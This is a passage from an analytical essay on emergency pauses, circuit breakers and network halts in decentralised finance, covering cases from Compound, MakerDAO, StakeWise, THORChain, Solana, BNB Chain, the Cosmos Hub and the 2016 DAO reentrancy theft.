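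In its 2019 audit, OpenZeppelin pointed out that the power to pause could also be abused deliberately. A guardian, or a friend of one, could borrow heavily to make a risky bet and have liquidations paused if the market went the wrong way. The borrower would keep any winnings and leave depositors with much of the loss, without ever touching their deposits. OpenZeppelin advised Compound to consider whether this risk outweighed the benefit of being able to stop a theft through the liquidation function. Compound kept the power and extended it to seizures of collateral triggered by bugs elsewhere. A wrongful pause of liquidations can cost much more than the 1% assumed at the start of this section, but only if prices fall far enough while it lasts.

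### Compound's missing switch

On 29 September 2021, Compound's token holders updated the contract that distributed COMP, the protocol's governance token, as a reward to users. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) records a vote of 729,781 to 0 for this change, Proposal 62. The proposal was meant to set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers and to fix an older bug, but it introduced a new bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due.

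The guardian could not stop the faulty payout of rewards, because it could pause only deposits, loans, transfers and liquidations. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reports that Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to turn the distribution off and that any change needed a seven-day governance process. That process delayed any fix to the faulty code. Compound had adopted the delay, Blockworks explains, to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through and to make the company less central.

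Leshner thought at first that the loss could not exceed 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million, because the rest of the rewards sat in a separate reservoir. But anyone could call the function that moved tokens out of the reservoir. On 3 October somebody called it, which moved about 202,000 more COMP into the faulty contract.

Within hours of the discovery, a community member proposed temporarily switching off all rewards. This measure, Proposal 63, passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221. Its author cancelled it on 6 October because other companies' software claimed COMP automatically and would have stopped working if those claims failed. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without breaking that software and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty code did.

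By Compound Digest's count, users had returned about 163,000 of the COMP they had wrongly claimed, and roughly 200,000 were still missing. The missing tokens were worth about $57 million at the price The Block used. The community could only ask for them back and record who owed what.

A switch to pause reward claims would have partly helped. The Block's early count showed that 168,000 COMP had already been claimed. If a guardian had stopped claims at that point, roughly 195,000 of the 363,000 wrongly claimed tokens would have stayed in the contract.

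A guardian with few powers is easier to trust, but it may be unable to pause the function that fails. Compound's designers deliberately kept the guardian's powers narrow, and a reward claim didn't look like a place where depositors could lose money. Depositors didn't lose any, since the loss fell on the protocol's stock of its own tokens.

### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown

MakerDAO issued the stablecoin DAI as loans to borrowers, who locked up collateral to back it. From November 2019, holders of the governance token MKR could shut down the whole system by sending their tokens to a dedicated contract. Once the contract had received 50,000 MKR, about 5% of the supply, anyone could start the shutdown.

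The system then stopped issuing DAI and fixed a final price for each kind of collateral. Borrowers could take back any collateral beyond what they owed. After a waiting period, DAI holders could exchange their DAI for a proportional share of the rest. If the collateral fell short of the debt, DAI holders shared the loss. They also received assets such as ether instead of dollars, so they might lose more if the price dropped before they could sell.

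Shutdown was partly a defence against MakerDAO's own voters. If a majority approved a proposal to steal the collateral, a minority with 5% of the tokens could close the system during the delay before the proposal took effect. A majority vote on whether to pause would not have helped, because the attackers would have won it.

To deter frivolous use, the contract destroyed the tokens that people paid in. At the late-2019 price of roughly $500 per MKR, starting a shutdown cost about $25 million. That is a lot for holders who only suspect an attack, but perhaps not for a rival or a speculator who would profit from DAI's closure. MakerDAO later raised the number of tokens required, which made a malicious shutdown more expensive but also made it harder for honest holders to organise one.

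In May 2020, MakerDAO used a planned shutdown to close Sai, DAI's predecessor, after most users had moved to DAI. It never closed DAI this way. When a crash in March 2020 left the system with millions of dollars of uncovered debt, MakerDAO sold newly created MKR tokens to cover it and kept DAI running. Elem and Talmon list the shutdown mechanism as deprecated.

An orderly closure had probably become much harder by then. MakerDAO had put a good part of its reserves into Treasury bonds and other assets outside the blockchain, which a contract cannot divide among DAI holders. Many other protocols also relied on DAI. In the USDC crisis of March 2023, MakerDAO's holders responded much more narrowly, by changing the settings of one module.

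MakerDAO's switch had no gap like Compound's, but it was too destructive for most emergencies. A selective pause is a compromise between the two, provided that its designers guess correctly which parts to cover. Guardians can also act before anyone attacks. In May 2026 the committee of ssv.network, a staking network, invoked its emergency powers over a critical bug found internally after an upgrade. It then explained its decision in *Publication of the use of the Multi-Sig emergency powers* (2026).

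### StakeWise uses a power and votes to give it up

StakeWise issues osETH and osGNO, tokens that represent staked deposits. On 3 November 2025 a hacker stole about $128 million from the exchange Balancer, including some of these tokens. The flaw was in Balancer's code, so pausing StakeWise's contracts would not have returned anything. But StakeWise's community organisation owned the token contracts, which let it appoint a "controller" that could create and destroy tokens in any account.

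According to DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds*, the seven members of StakeWise's emergency multisig made the organisation's wallet a controller late that night. They then destroyed the tokens in the hacker's wallet, created the same number in their own wallets, and removed the controller. They recovered about $19 million in osETH and $1.7 million in osGNO, though Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, put the total about $1 million lower. Jain (2025), in *StakeWise recovers majority of stolen osETH after Balancer hack*, reports that the recovered osETH was 73.5% of the amount stolen. The hacker had already exchanged the rest for ether, which StakeWise could not recover.

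This goes well beyond what a guardian can do. A pause would at most have stopped all holders, including the hacker, from moving the tokens. The multisig took the tokens back from the hacker's account without affecting anyone else's, and it could have taken them from an honest holder in the same way.

StakeWise said that the multisig had never used its emergency powers before and should never do so again. *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* proposed permanently giving up ownership of both token contracts, because an attacker might deceive the signers or compromise the multisig. The multisig would remain, but only to block malicious transactions. StakeWise's *Treasury* describes a committee with that role, which can reject a transaction if four of its seven members sign.

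The proposal passed in December with 5.76 million votes and no opposition, according to DefiLlama's *StakeWise*. The voters held SWISE, StakeWise's governance token. Holding osETH gave nobody a vote, although the power could harm or rescue osETH holders.

Giving up the power means that a thief who steals osETH from another protocol will be able to keep it, and that StakeWise will no longer be able to appoint controllers for new products. The proposal therefore postponed the change for osGNO until StakeWise had launched Boost, a feature that needed its own controller.

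## The case for stops triggered by rules

StakeWise's signers had to notice the theft, agree on a response and sign it late at night, and holders of osETH could not have known what the signers would decide. Supporters of circuit breakers would rather write the decision into the code. The contract then applies the stop at once, and depositors can read the conditions before they deposit, much as Liquity's borrowers could read when they might face liquidation.

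No guardian can interrupt an attack that takes a single transaction, but a limit in the contract's own code runs as part of that transaction and can make it fail. Meir Bank of Fluid Protocol argued in The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* that teams usually realise what is happening too late to fix anything.

### Limiting how fast money can leave

In mid-2023, Bank and Philippe Dumonet proposed ERC-7265, a standard circuit breaker for Ethereum contracts (Blockworks, *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts*, 2023). The protected contract sends its withdrawals through a separate breaker contract, which tracks how much has left. If outflows exceed a limit, the breaker halts them for a cooling-off period. Developers choose whether the breaker rejects withdrawals attempted during that period or holds the tokens until it ends.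 Holding them gives the team time to look for the thief's withdrawal, but someone must then judge which withdrawal that is, and the rule was meant to avoid such judgements.

Other limits slow withdrawals without halting them. Suppose a pool holds $100 million and releases at most 5% of that sum each hour. An attacker who finds a bug can take $5 million in the first hour instead of everything. But if holders of 30% of the pool want to withdraw after bad news, the last of them have to wait for the sixth hourly allowance.

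| Hourly limit | Most a thief can take in one hour | Most a thief can take in three hours | Hourly allowances before 30% can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $3 million | 30 |
| 5% | $5 million | $15 million | 6 |
| 10% | $10 million | $30 million | 3 |
| 30% | $30 million | $90 million | 1 |

Halving the possible loss doubles the queue for withdrawals. The queue also gives depositors a reason to withdraw at the first rumour, since those who ask late may wait for hours.

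The limit's effect depends partly on how it is calculated and when it resets. QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks* recommends a percentage over a fixed sum, because a team may fail to update a fixed sum correctly as the pool grows. If the contract recalculates the 5% each hour from the remaining balance, the allowance shrinks each time, and the last of the 30% have to wait until the seventh hour. An allowance that resets on the hour also lets a thief take $5 million just before the reset and another $5 million just after.

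Bridges often cap transfers with an allowance that refills gradually. Chainlink's *Rate Limit Management Overview* compares the limits in its cross-chain transfer system to buckets that refill over time. If a bucket holds $5 million and refills at $5 million an hour, a thief can empty it immediately and then take the refill as it arrives, for a total of $10 million in the first hour. To cap losses at $5 million in any hour, a designer must make the bucket's capacity and an hour's refill add up to no more than $5 million.

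### Using up the allowance on purpose

Someone can also use the withdrawal limit to lock other depositors in. Suppose Carol has $5 million in the pool. She withdraws it as soon as an hourly allowance opens, deposits it again, and repeats this every hour. If the contract counts only withdrawals, nobody else can withdraw, and Carol pays little more than transaction fees. If the pool allows a deposit and a withdrawal in one transaction, she can use a flash loan instead of her own $5 million.

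Carol might do this because she borrows from the pool and wants the depositors' money to stay there. Or she may hope to liquidate loans elsewhere that the other depositors need their money to rescue.

One remedy is to allow more withdrawals when new deposits arrive. The breaker described in Upside's *Circuit Breaker, Pausing, and Liquidity Stress* has a main allowance that refills and a second one that grows with recent deposits. Carol's repeated deposits would then create much of the allowance that her withdrawals use. She could still block the exit by withdrawing old deposits and leaving them out, but blocking it for six allowances would require $30 million of her own money in the pool. A breaker that halts all outflows is easier to abuse, because a single large withdrawal may trip it.

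### Stopping when the books don't balance

A rule can also compare what a system holds with what it should hold. THORChain is a network that swaps coins between blockchains, such as bitcoin for ether, and its node operators jointly control the vaults that hold the coins. They have refused to block stolen funds that pass through the network, but they stop trading when a vault holds less than it should.

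According to THORChain's *Security*, each node compares a vault's recorded balance with the coins at the vault's address. If the address is short by more than $500 of any asset, the node reports the vault as insolvent. Once a third of the active nodes have reported the same vault on one chain, swaps and payouts on that chain stop. They resume automatically when the vault is solvent again.

THORChain also delays large payouts by up to about an hour, and splitting a payout into many small ones doesn't avoid the delay. The delay gives operators time to stop a theft before the coins leave. It is also meant to make reporting a bug more profitable than exploiting it.

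A lending market could apply a similar test to prices. When Compound's oracle overvalued sdeUSD by more than a fifth, a rule that suspended new loans whenever two price sources differed by more than 10% would have stopped the borrowing without Gauntlet having to notice the error first. But the contract would need a reliable second price, and anyone able to manipulate that price could suspend new loans at will.

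A solvency check usually detects a loss only after it has happened. In May 2026 an attacker who had become a node operator two days earlier reconstructed the key to one of THORChain's five vaults and took about $10.7 million. THORChain (2026) reports that the check detected the shortfall within minutes and halted signing and trading on six chains within about 52 minutes, but the funds had already been taken.

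THORChain also had a preventive check. Before signing a payout, each node simulated it and refused to sign if it would leave the vault insolvent. This didn't help either, because such a check protects only against transactions that have to pass through it, and the attacker had the whole key and could sign without the other nodes.

### The THORChain stop of 31 October 2026

The automatic pause on 31 October 2026 followed a much smaller loss, which apparently did not involve theft. Until an Ethereum block is final, validators can replace it with a competing one, which is called a reorganisation. Maldonado (2026), in *THORChain reabre 10 de 13 cadenas tras el bug de reembolso*, reports that a reorganisation of one block made THORChain refund 10 ETH to a customer twice for the same deposit.

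A solvency check can catch such an error by comparing the vault's recorded balance with its actual balance. The vault received 10 ETH and paid out 20, so it ended up 10 ETH short. If THORChain's software also counted the deposit twice, its records showed 20 ETH in and 20 ETH out, and only this comparison would reveal the gap, which is far above the $500 that the current rule allows.

THORChain already had defences against reorganisations. It waits for more confirmations when a deposit is large, so that reversing the deposit would cost attackers more than they would gain. Zellic's *Potential insolvency issues arising from losses due to chain reorgs*, part of an audit of the software for Bitcoin-like networks, describes another defence. If a deposit disappears in a reorganisation, the nodes report it as missing and THORChain reverses its effects. This procedure is for deposits that disappear,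 but in October one deposit led to two payments.

After the automatic pause, node operators suspended swaps on at least ten networks, so the widest part of the stop was a human decision. Maldonado reports that ten of THORChain's 13 chains were working again by 5 November. THORChain's *Emergency Procedures* encourages operators to pause the whole network if in any doubt, since other operators can easily undo a mistaken pause. One node can stop everything for 720 blocks, roughly an hour, and each further node can add another 720.

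Stopping trading on several networks for days may well have cost users more than 10 ETH. But the operators could hardly have known at first whether someone could repeat the double refund deliberately, or whether other chains had the same flaw, so a wide stop for a few hours seems reasonable. It is harder to judge whether the later days of the stop were necessary.

A similar stop had occurred earlier, on 1 October 2023, when the solvency check halted trading on Ethereum for about eight hours. THORChain (2023) gave the probable cause as a vault paying twice while transaction fees were volatile. The vaults probably were short of money, so it is slightly unfair to call these stops false alarms. But the check does not distinguish a bookkeeping error from a theft, and customers lose access either way.

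People raise false alarms too. According to THORChain (2024), a few operators halted bitcoin payouts in November 2024 over a suspicious transaction and lifted the halt once they had cleared up their suspicions.

When THORChain introduced its automatic checks, it warned users to expect more frequent pauses and planned to make the checks less sensitive as the network became more stable. Recently it has made them more sensitive instead. According to its account of the May theft, the thresholds were a 1% shortfall and reports from 66% of nodes. In the current documentation, they are $500 and a third of nodes. The older rule would have ignored 10 ETH missing from a vault of 2,000 ETH, a shortfall of 0.5%.

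### Checking a transaction before it runs

Phylax Systems, a security company, tries to reject harmful transactions before they do damage. Developers who use its Credible Layer write "assertions", short programs that define what must never happen, and register them on the chain. Software running beside the sequencer simulates each transaction and drops it if the result would violate an assertion. Linea built this into its sequencer in January 2026.

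The lending protocol Euler uses a rule that a healthy account must not become open to liquidation within a single transaction. Suppose Bob has borrowed $100 against $150 of ether, and a bug lets him move $60 of the ether to another account without the usual check. He now has the $100 he borrowed and the $60 he moved, and only $90 of collateral backs the depositors' $100 loan. The rule would stop this transaction even if nobody knew about the bug, because it tests only the result.

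Elem and Talmon write that this design has no false positives "by construction". This is true only in the sense that the software drops exactly the transactions that break the written rule. A badly written rule will still block innocent transactions. Taken literally, Euler's rule would also block an accurate price update that makes Bob's loan liquidatable, because the update is itself a transaction. The developer therefore has to specify which actions the rule covers.

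The rules may also cover too little. Early adopters registered between one and six assertions each, and a theft that violates none of them is not stopped. The public list of assertions helps users and regulators, as Linea says, but attackers can read it too.

Developers can add assertions without changing their contracts, and Linea's *Write and deploy assertions* points out that this works even for contracts that nobody can change. Assertions could therefore reduce the danger from undiscovered bugs, which is the main danger of unstoppable code. However, users of such a contract then depend on the sequencer's operator, who controls whether the software enforces the rules. Outsiders could test a suspicious transaction against the assertions, which are public, but they would discover too late that the operator had let a theft through. *Credible Blocks*, which describes the design, leaves for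 future work the use of secure hardware to verify that the operator applies the rules honestly.

### Slow thefts and changeable limits

Anyone who can read a limit can try to stay below it. If a breaker halts withdrawals when more than 5% of a $100 million pool leaves in an hour, a thief who takes $4.9 million each hour never trips it and empties the pool in 21 hours. This is still much better than losing everything in seconds, if somebody notices and can intervene. Outflow limits therefore complement guardians more than they replace them.

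Depositors also need to know who can change the rule. On Chainlink's bridges, authorised operators can change a rate limit immediately. If they can set it close to zero, they can effectively pause the bridge. If they can raise it without delay, a thief who steals their keys can remove the protection just before taking the money.

THORChain's operators can switch the solvency check off. In a maintenance notice, THORChain told them to do so ten minutes before an upgrade to its vault system and to turn it back on afterwards, with trading halted throughout. This was probably sensible, since moving coins between vaults could have set off the check. But the check's reliability still depends on the people who control the setting.

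Compound separates pausing from unpausing, which suggests a better arrangement. A small group could tighten a limit immediately but loosen it only after a delay, so depositors could leave first. The group could still trap depositors by tightening the limit too far, so the code would also need to guarantee a minimum withdrawal rate that nobody could reduce.

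## Halting a whole network, and what it costs bystanders

A pause or a withdrawal limit affects the people who use one application, and sometimes the applications that depend on it. A halt stops a whole network, so nobody can transact on it, including people who had nothing to do with the problem. Some halts are accidents, in which validators fail to agree on the next block. In others, validators stop on purpose to interrupt a theft or fix a flaw.

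### Why a missing third can stop a chain

On many proof-of-stake chains, a block needs the approval of validators with two-thirds of the voting power. THORChain, for example, produces no block until at least 67% of its nodes agree on the contents.

Suppose a broken connection splits the validators into two equal halves. If half the votes were enough, each side could approve its own blocks, and Alice could spend the same coins once on each side. With a two-thirds rule, neither side can approve anything, so the chain halts until the connection is back.

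The figure of two-thirds comes from balancing two dangers. Let q be the share of votes that a block needs and f the share that dishonest validators hold. Any two groups that each hold q must overlap by at least 2q − 1. Two conflicting blocks can both pass only if everyone in the overlap votes for both, which honest validators never do, so the overlap has to be larger than f. But dishonest validators may also refuse to vote, so the honest ones must be able to reach q alone. The two conditions are

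2q − 1 > f and 1 − f ≥ q

Both can hold only if f is below one-third, and setting q at about two-thirds tolerates the most dishonesty. But the holders of slightly more than a third of the voting power can then halt the network for everyone, whether they are malicious, offline or trying to help.

Ethereum requires two-thirds for finality but not for producing blocks. If too few validators vote, the rest keep adding blocks, and users' transactions still go through, but those blocks stay reversible until enough votes arrive. After more than four epochs (about 26 minutes) without finality, the protocol starts an "inactivity leak", which takes ether from the validators who aren't voting. The balance of such a validator after t epochs is roughly

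B(t) = B₀ e^(−t²/2²⁵)

Absent validators lose only about 0.15% of their stake on the first day, but the loss accelerates. As their stake shrinks, the other validators' share of the total rises until it reaches two-thirds and finality returns. This takes about a week if 35% of the stake is offline, two weeks if 40% is, and about three weeks if 50% is. In May 2023 Ethereum twice stopped finalizing blocks, the second time for about an hour, and people could still trade and repay loans.

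The drawback is that if a split lasts for weeks, each side drains the stake of the validators missing from it and eventually finalizes its own record. Ethereum's designers in effect bet that people would notice and repair such a split in time, and that a chain that stops at every serious fault would do more harm than one that keeps running.

### Solana's outages

Solana, a fast proof-of-stake network, made the opposite choice. *A Complete History of Solana Outages*, by Helius, a company that runs Solana infrastructure, argues that halting is much better than corrupting the ledger. It counts seven outages since the network launched in 2020 and attributes five to software bugs and two to floods of transactions. The first was in December 2020. The table lists the other six, with lengths from the official reports.

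| Start | Length | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2021 | 17 hours | Bots flooded the network during a token sale, and validators ran out of memory |
| 30 April 2022 | 7 hours | Bots competed to buy a new digital collectible, and validators ran out of memory |
| 1 June 2022 | 4½ hours | Validators disagreed about whether a repeated transaction was valid |
| 30 September 2022 | 8¼ hours | One operator's main and spare machines proposed different blocks, which exposed a bug |
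| 25 February 2023 | Nearly 20 hours, including a slow start | An oversized block circulated endlessly between validators |
| 6 February 2024 | 5 hours | Validators got stuck preparing the same program again and again |

Together these come to roughly 60 hours, or about 0.3% of the time between the first and the last.

The voting rule halted Solana in June 2022, after a bug split the validators. A user resent a failed transaction, and some validators treated the second attempt as valid while others rejected the block that contained it. According to the Solana Foundation's *06-01-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report* (2022), more than 33% accepted the block, but fewer than the 66% needed to reach a decision, so neither group could continue without the other.

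To restart the network, the operators first agree in a public chat channel on the last block that enough validators had confirmed. Each operator then copies the ledger at that point, installs any new software and reboots. Block production resumes when validators with at least 80% of the stake are back online. Helius explains that the threshold is 80% instead of two-thirds so that the network can survive if some validators drop out again immediately.

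Writing a fix can take up most of an outage. According to the Solana Foundation's *9-14 Network Outage Initial Overview*, engineers spent 14 hours in September 2021 working on the software and coordinating more than 1,000 validators, but the network was running again two and a half hours after they released the patch. A year later, operators took longer to restart. The Solana Foundation's *09-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report* (2022) shows that 80% of the stake was back at 06:57 UTC, nearly six hours after the restart instructions went out at 01:10. The developers identified the likely bug half an hour after that, so the operators had restarted the network without knowing what had stopped it. It took until 7 October for validators with 90% of the stake to install the fix.

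Choosing the restart point can also go wrong. QuickNode's *Solana Mainnet* (2023) records that during the February 2023 restart, Solana's engineers asked operators to pause because they had found a discrepancy in the chosen block. If the point is too early, users lose transactions they thought had gone through. The Solana Foundation's *02-25-23 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report* (2023) states that the restart undid no finalized transactions of economic value. To guard against lost transactions, a Solana validator includes only votes in its blocks, not users' transactions, when its latest vote is at least 400 slots (about 160 seconds) ahead of the last finalized block.

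The bots that flooded Solana in April 2022 were trying to buy a collectible, not attack the network. It had a fixed price and went to whoever called the contract first, so each bot gained by sending as many requests as it could. The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report* (2022) puts the traffic at six million transactions per second. Solana later let users pay more for priority and gave validators bandwidth in proportion to their stake, which made flooding less profitable.

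Having many validators gives a network little protection against a software bug if they all run the same software. In February 2024, validators holding more than 95% of Solana's stake were running a version with the same bug, so nearly every validator got stuck on the same block, according to Anza's *02-06-24 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report* (2024). Anza, which develops Solana's main validator software, adds that engineers had found the bug on a test network a week earlier and were about to release a patch.

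Solana has had no network-wide outage since then. In November 2026, COINTURK's *Solana ağı 1000 gündür kesinti yaşamadan çalışmayı sürdürdü* (2026) reported that the network had run for 1,000 days without one. But it came close on 12 August 2026, when a routing fault at the hosting company Teraswitch took 28.83% of the stake offline. At about 33.3%, Solana would have stopped finalizing transactions. BTC-ECHO's *Solana-Schock* reports that many validators were offline for about 33 minutes and that many of their backup systems failed too. The Solana Foundation (2026) credits its efforts to spread validators over more providers. Those efforts may well have kept the loss below that threshold, though Teraswitch still hosted more than Solana's limit of 25% of the stake. Sui, a newer network, also halted three times between November 2024 and May 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sui network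 outage halts block production for two hours* (2026).

### Halting to stop a theft

On 6 October 2022 an attacker exploited the bridge of BNB Chain, the network associated with the exchange Binance, and took tokens worth about $566 million. Most of the tokens were still on BNB Chain, and the attacker needed time to move them elsewhere. Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance* reports that 19 of the 26 validators halted the chain, which cut the loss to about $100 million. BNB Chain's organisers said they had contacted the validators "one by one". Some hours later the validators installed an update and restarted the chain.

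Zak Cole, an engineer, told Blockworks that the speed worried him. He doubted that a chain met his definition of a blockchain if somebody could shut it down by messaging a small group. Somebody could ask the same group to halt the chain for a worse reason, or a government could order the group to do so.

However, a large number of validators does not by itself prevent this. Researchers at Fidelity found that roughly 20 validator identities held more than a third of Solana's stake in the third quarter of 2026 (reported in EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated*, 2026). Under the one-third rule, about 20 operators could stop Solana if they agreed to, about as many as the 19 who stopped BNB Chain. They would need many others to restart it.

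On 3 November 2025, validators halted Berachain, a smaller network, because of the flaw in Balancer's code that also affected StakeWise. Berachain's own exchange used that code, which put about $12 million at risk. The core team prepared an emergency fork during the halt, and the operator of a trading bot who had taken the funds later returned about $12.8 million. The theft affected one exchange, but the halt also stopped people who had never used it from making transactions. They would have been much better off if a guardian could have paused only that exchange in time.

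### The Cosmos Hub stops over a secret flaw

Validators of the Cosmos Hub, the central chain in a family of networks that share software, halted the chain at 22:51 UTC on 30 November 2026, even though nothing had been stolen. They did so because of a flaw that, according to the Hub's team, nobody had exploited. The chain resumed at 11:05 the next morning, a little over 12 hours later.

The team released the patch only as a compiled program, without the source code. Altcoinlog's *Cosmos Hub restarts after 12-hour halt for binary-only security patch* (2026) explains that attackers can compare a published patch with the old version and find the bug while most validators are still vulnerable. There was no on-chain vote for the same reason, since a vote would have taken time and revealed the problem. The validators coordinated privately, and block production was to resume once those with 67% of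 the voting power had installed the patch.

In August, Cosmos Labs had openly published a fix for one of the bugs in a module that several Cosmos chains used. Three days later, an attacker drained almost 150 million KII tokens from wallets on one of them, KiiChain. Protos' *Cosmos Labs under fire over disclosure of bug affecting four blockchains* quotes KiiChain's complaint that publishing a fix before warning the affected chains reveals the flaw to "anyone reading the commit". The Cosmos Hub had also halted for over 24 hours in September after an attack on Neutron, a neighbouring chain (Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*).

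The secrecy required operators to put a good deal of trust in the team. They could compare the program's checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, with the one the team had posted. A match showed that the file was the one the team had released, but not that it did only what the team claimed. If someone had taken over the team's release process, operators might have installed that person's software on most of the network within hours.

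Solana handled a similar problem in August 2024 without halting. An outside researcher had found a bug that would let an attacker crash validators. Helius recounts that members of the Solana Foundation and other teams contacted validators privately, had them check the message against a code that well-known people had posted publicly, and sent the patch at an agreed time. Six hours later, validators with more than two-thirds of the stake had installed it. Critics said this showed how centralized Solana was. Dan Albert, the foundation's executive director, answered that being able to contact some 1,500 independent operators, who take part voluntarily, is not the same as controlling them.

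Patching quietly spares bystanders a halt, but the network stays vulnerable until enough operators have installed the patch. That risk was smaller for Solana, where the worst likely outcome was itself a halt. If a flaw would let an attacker steal or create tokens, the case for halting first is stronger. As of 1 December, the Cosmos Hub's team had not disclosed its flaw, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it justified a 12-hour halt.

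### What bystanders lose

During a halt, borrowers cannot repay loans or add collateral, and depositors cannot withdraw. CoinDesk (2021) reported that activity froze across Solana's trading, staking and lending projects when the network stopped in September 2021. A guardian who pauses one lending market can leave repayments open, but validators who halt a network stop repayments too.

Token prices keep moving on other exchanges during a halt, and the halt may push them down. The token of MANTRA, another Cosmos network, fell by more than 18% after its chain halted in August 2026, then recovered part of the loss (CryptoPotato, *MANTRA Freezes Blockchain After Cosmos EVM Incident as Token Hits New Low*, 2026). In June 2022 Solana's token, SOL, was down nearly 13% over a day (Fortune, 2022), but it was already falling before the outage. During the February 2024 outage it fell only from $96.43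 to $93.36 and soon recovered (Fortune, 2024).

A borrower then has the same problem Bob had during the full pause described earlier. He can't repay until the chain restarts, and liquidation software may be faster than he is. If his collateral is the chain's own token, the halt may lower its price enough to put him at risk of liquidation.

Depositors can lose money too. After a halt, the contract keeps using the last price from before it until the oracle writes a new one. Anyone whose transaction goes through first can borrow against the fallen token at its old price and never repay, as traders could have done with sdeUSD on Compound. Delayed liquidations can also cost depositors money, as they can under a pause.

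Some people regain access later than others after a halt. CoinDesk (2022) reported that after the April 2022 outage, the Phantom wallet and the exchange Mango Markets struggled because the companies that connect applications to the network were still recovering. Traders with their own nodes could presumably act sooner. After the June 2022 outage, validators restarted the network with one kind of transaction disabled. Some custodians who keep their keys offline depended on that kind of transaction, so they may have been unable to move customers' funds even though the network was running.

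Exchanges usually suspend transfers as well. During the Cosmos Hub's halt in November 2026, Coinbase stopped deposits and withdrawals of ATOM, the Hub's token, and accepted only limit orders, in which the trader names a price. Kraken warned of delays, according to Coin Insider's *Cosmos Hub Halt Disrupts ATOM Transfers on Major Exchanges*. Customers who already had ATOM on Coinbase could still sell it. People who had avoided relying on a company by holding ATOM in their own accounts were worse off, because they could not send it to an exchange.

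The official reports on Solana's outages explain the software faults in detail but do not estimate how much users lost because of the outages. After the September 2021 outage, the Solana Foundation said that "no funds were lost", meaning that the balances on the chain were correct. That does not show how many borrowers faced liquidation or how many traders could not close positions they wanted to close.

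### Aave's grace period

Aave's Sentinel, the grace period mentioned earlier, partly protects users on rollups. If a rollup's sequencer fails, most users are cut off, but a few with enough technical knowledge can still submit transactions through Ethereum. Without the grace period, those few could liquidate everyone else's positions.

The Sentinel contract therefore checks a feed that records when the sequencer goes down and when it comes back. Aave blocks new loans and most liquidations until the sequencer has been running again for a set time, such as an hour. Borrowers can use that time to repay or add collateral, and the oracle can update its prices before anyone borrows at an old one.

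Liquidators may act even during the grace period if a loan's "health factor", Aave's measure of its safety, falls below 0.95. Liquidation normally becomes possible at a health factor of 1. With a $100 loan and a liquidation point of $120, Bob is therefore protected only while his collateral is worth between $114 and $120. If he started with $150, a fall of 22% leaves him with $117 and an hour to repay, but a fall of 25% leaves him with $112.50 and no grace period. The 0.95 threshold is a sensible compromise with depositors, who would otherwise have to wait while the riskiest loans got worse.

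A lending market on a chain that halts entirely could similarly treat an unusually long gap between two blocks as an outage and start the grace period itself. Neither version helps people who needed to sell or make a payment during the halt.

### What a halt can save

Defenders reply that a halt delays bystanders by some hours, whereas victims of a theft may lose everything. CryptoPotato's *Cosmos Labs Urges EVM Chains to Halt* describes how KiiChain's attacker used the same technique 18 times against different targets before the chain halted. KiiChain said the halt prevented further thefts and froze what remained on the network. It also argued that validators can halt a chain much faster than they can patch it, because patching requires them to review, test and install new software.

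The BNB Chain halt kept about $466 million from leaving, while applications on the chain held $5.45 billion. Roughly, the halt would have cost more than it saved if bystanders with money in those applications had lost more than 8.5% of it on average. The $466 million probably overstates the savings, since selling that many stolen tokens drives down the price. KiiChain's attacker sold tokens with a market value of over $9 million for only $1.6 million. If BNB Chain's attacker had realised the same share, the halt would have saved about $83 million, and the break-even loss for bystanders would fall to about 1.5%. That still seems more than most people would lose from a stop of a few hours, although a liquidated borrower could easily lose more.

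The same calculation favours a halt much less when the theft is small compared with everything else on the network, or when the thief has already moved the money to another chain. It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Validators can halt a chain without asking its users, and nobody compensates a borrower who is liquidated because of a halt that saved someone else's deposit.

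A halt also leaves the stolen tokens in the thief's account, and his keys will work again as soon as the chain restarts. To keep him from using the tokens, the validators have to restart with software that treats his account differently from everyone else's.

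## Rewriting the record: the DAO fork and later decisions

Ethereum's operators installed software of this kind on 20 July 2016. It moved about 12 million ether from accounts connected with an investment fund, The DAO, into a contract that paid refunds. Nobody had halted the network to stop the theft. A delay in the fund's code kept the stolen ether in place for weeks while people argued about what to do.

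### How the theft worked

The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was a venture fund without managers. It began selling tokens on 30 April 2016, and by the end of May it had collected about 11.5 million ether, worth over $150 million and close to 14% of all ether. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund and would share any profits. Volunteers called curators would verify contractors' identities.

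Token holders who wanted to leave could call a function named splitDAO, which moved their share of the ether into a new "child DAO". Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) points out that the designers had meant this function to protect users. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the theft to the order of its steps. The function first worked out how much ether to move:

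payout = b × E / S

Here b is the number of tokens the caller holds, E is the ether available for the split, and S is the total number of tokens. The function sent that amount to the child DAO, then paid the caller any reward they had earned, and set b to zero only at the end.

The flaw was in the reward payment. When a contract sends ether to another contract, the recipient's code runs, and the attacker's contract used that moment to call splitDAO again. E and S were fixed when the split was set up, and b had not yet changed, so the second and third calls each moved the same amount as the first.

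Suppose Mallory has 10,000 tokens, which entitle her to 100 ether. If her contract repeats the call 20 times, the child DAO receives 2,000 ether before the function sets her balance to zero. If the function had set her balance to zero before paying, the second call would have moved no ether.

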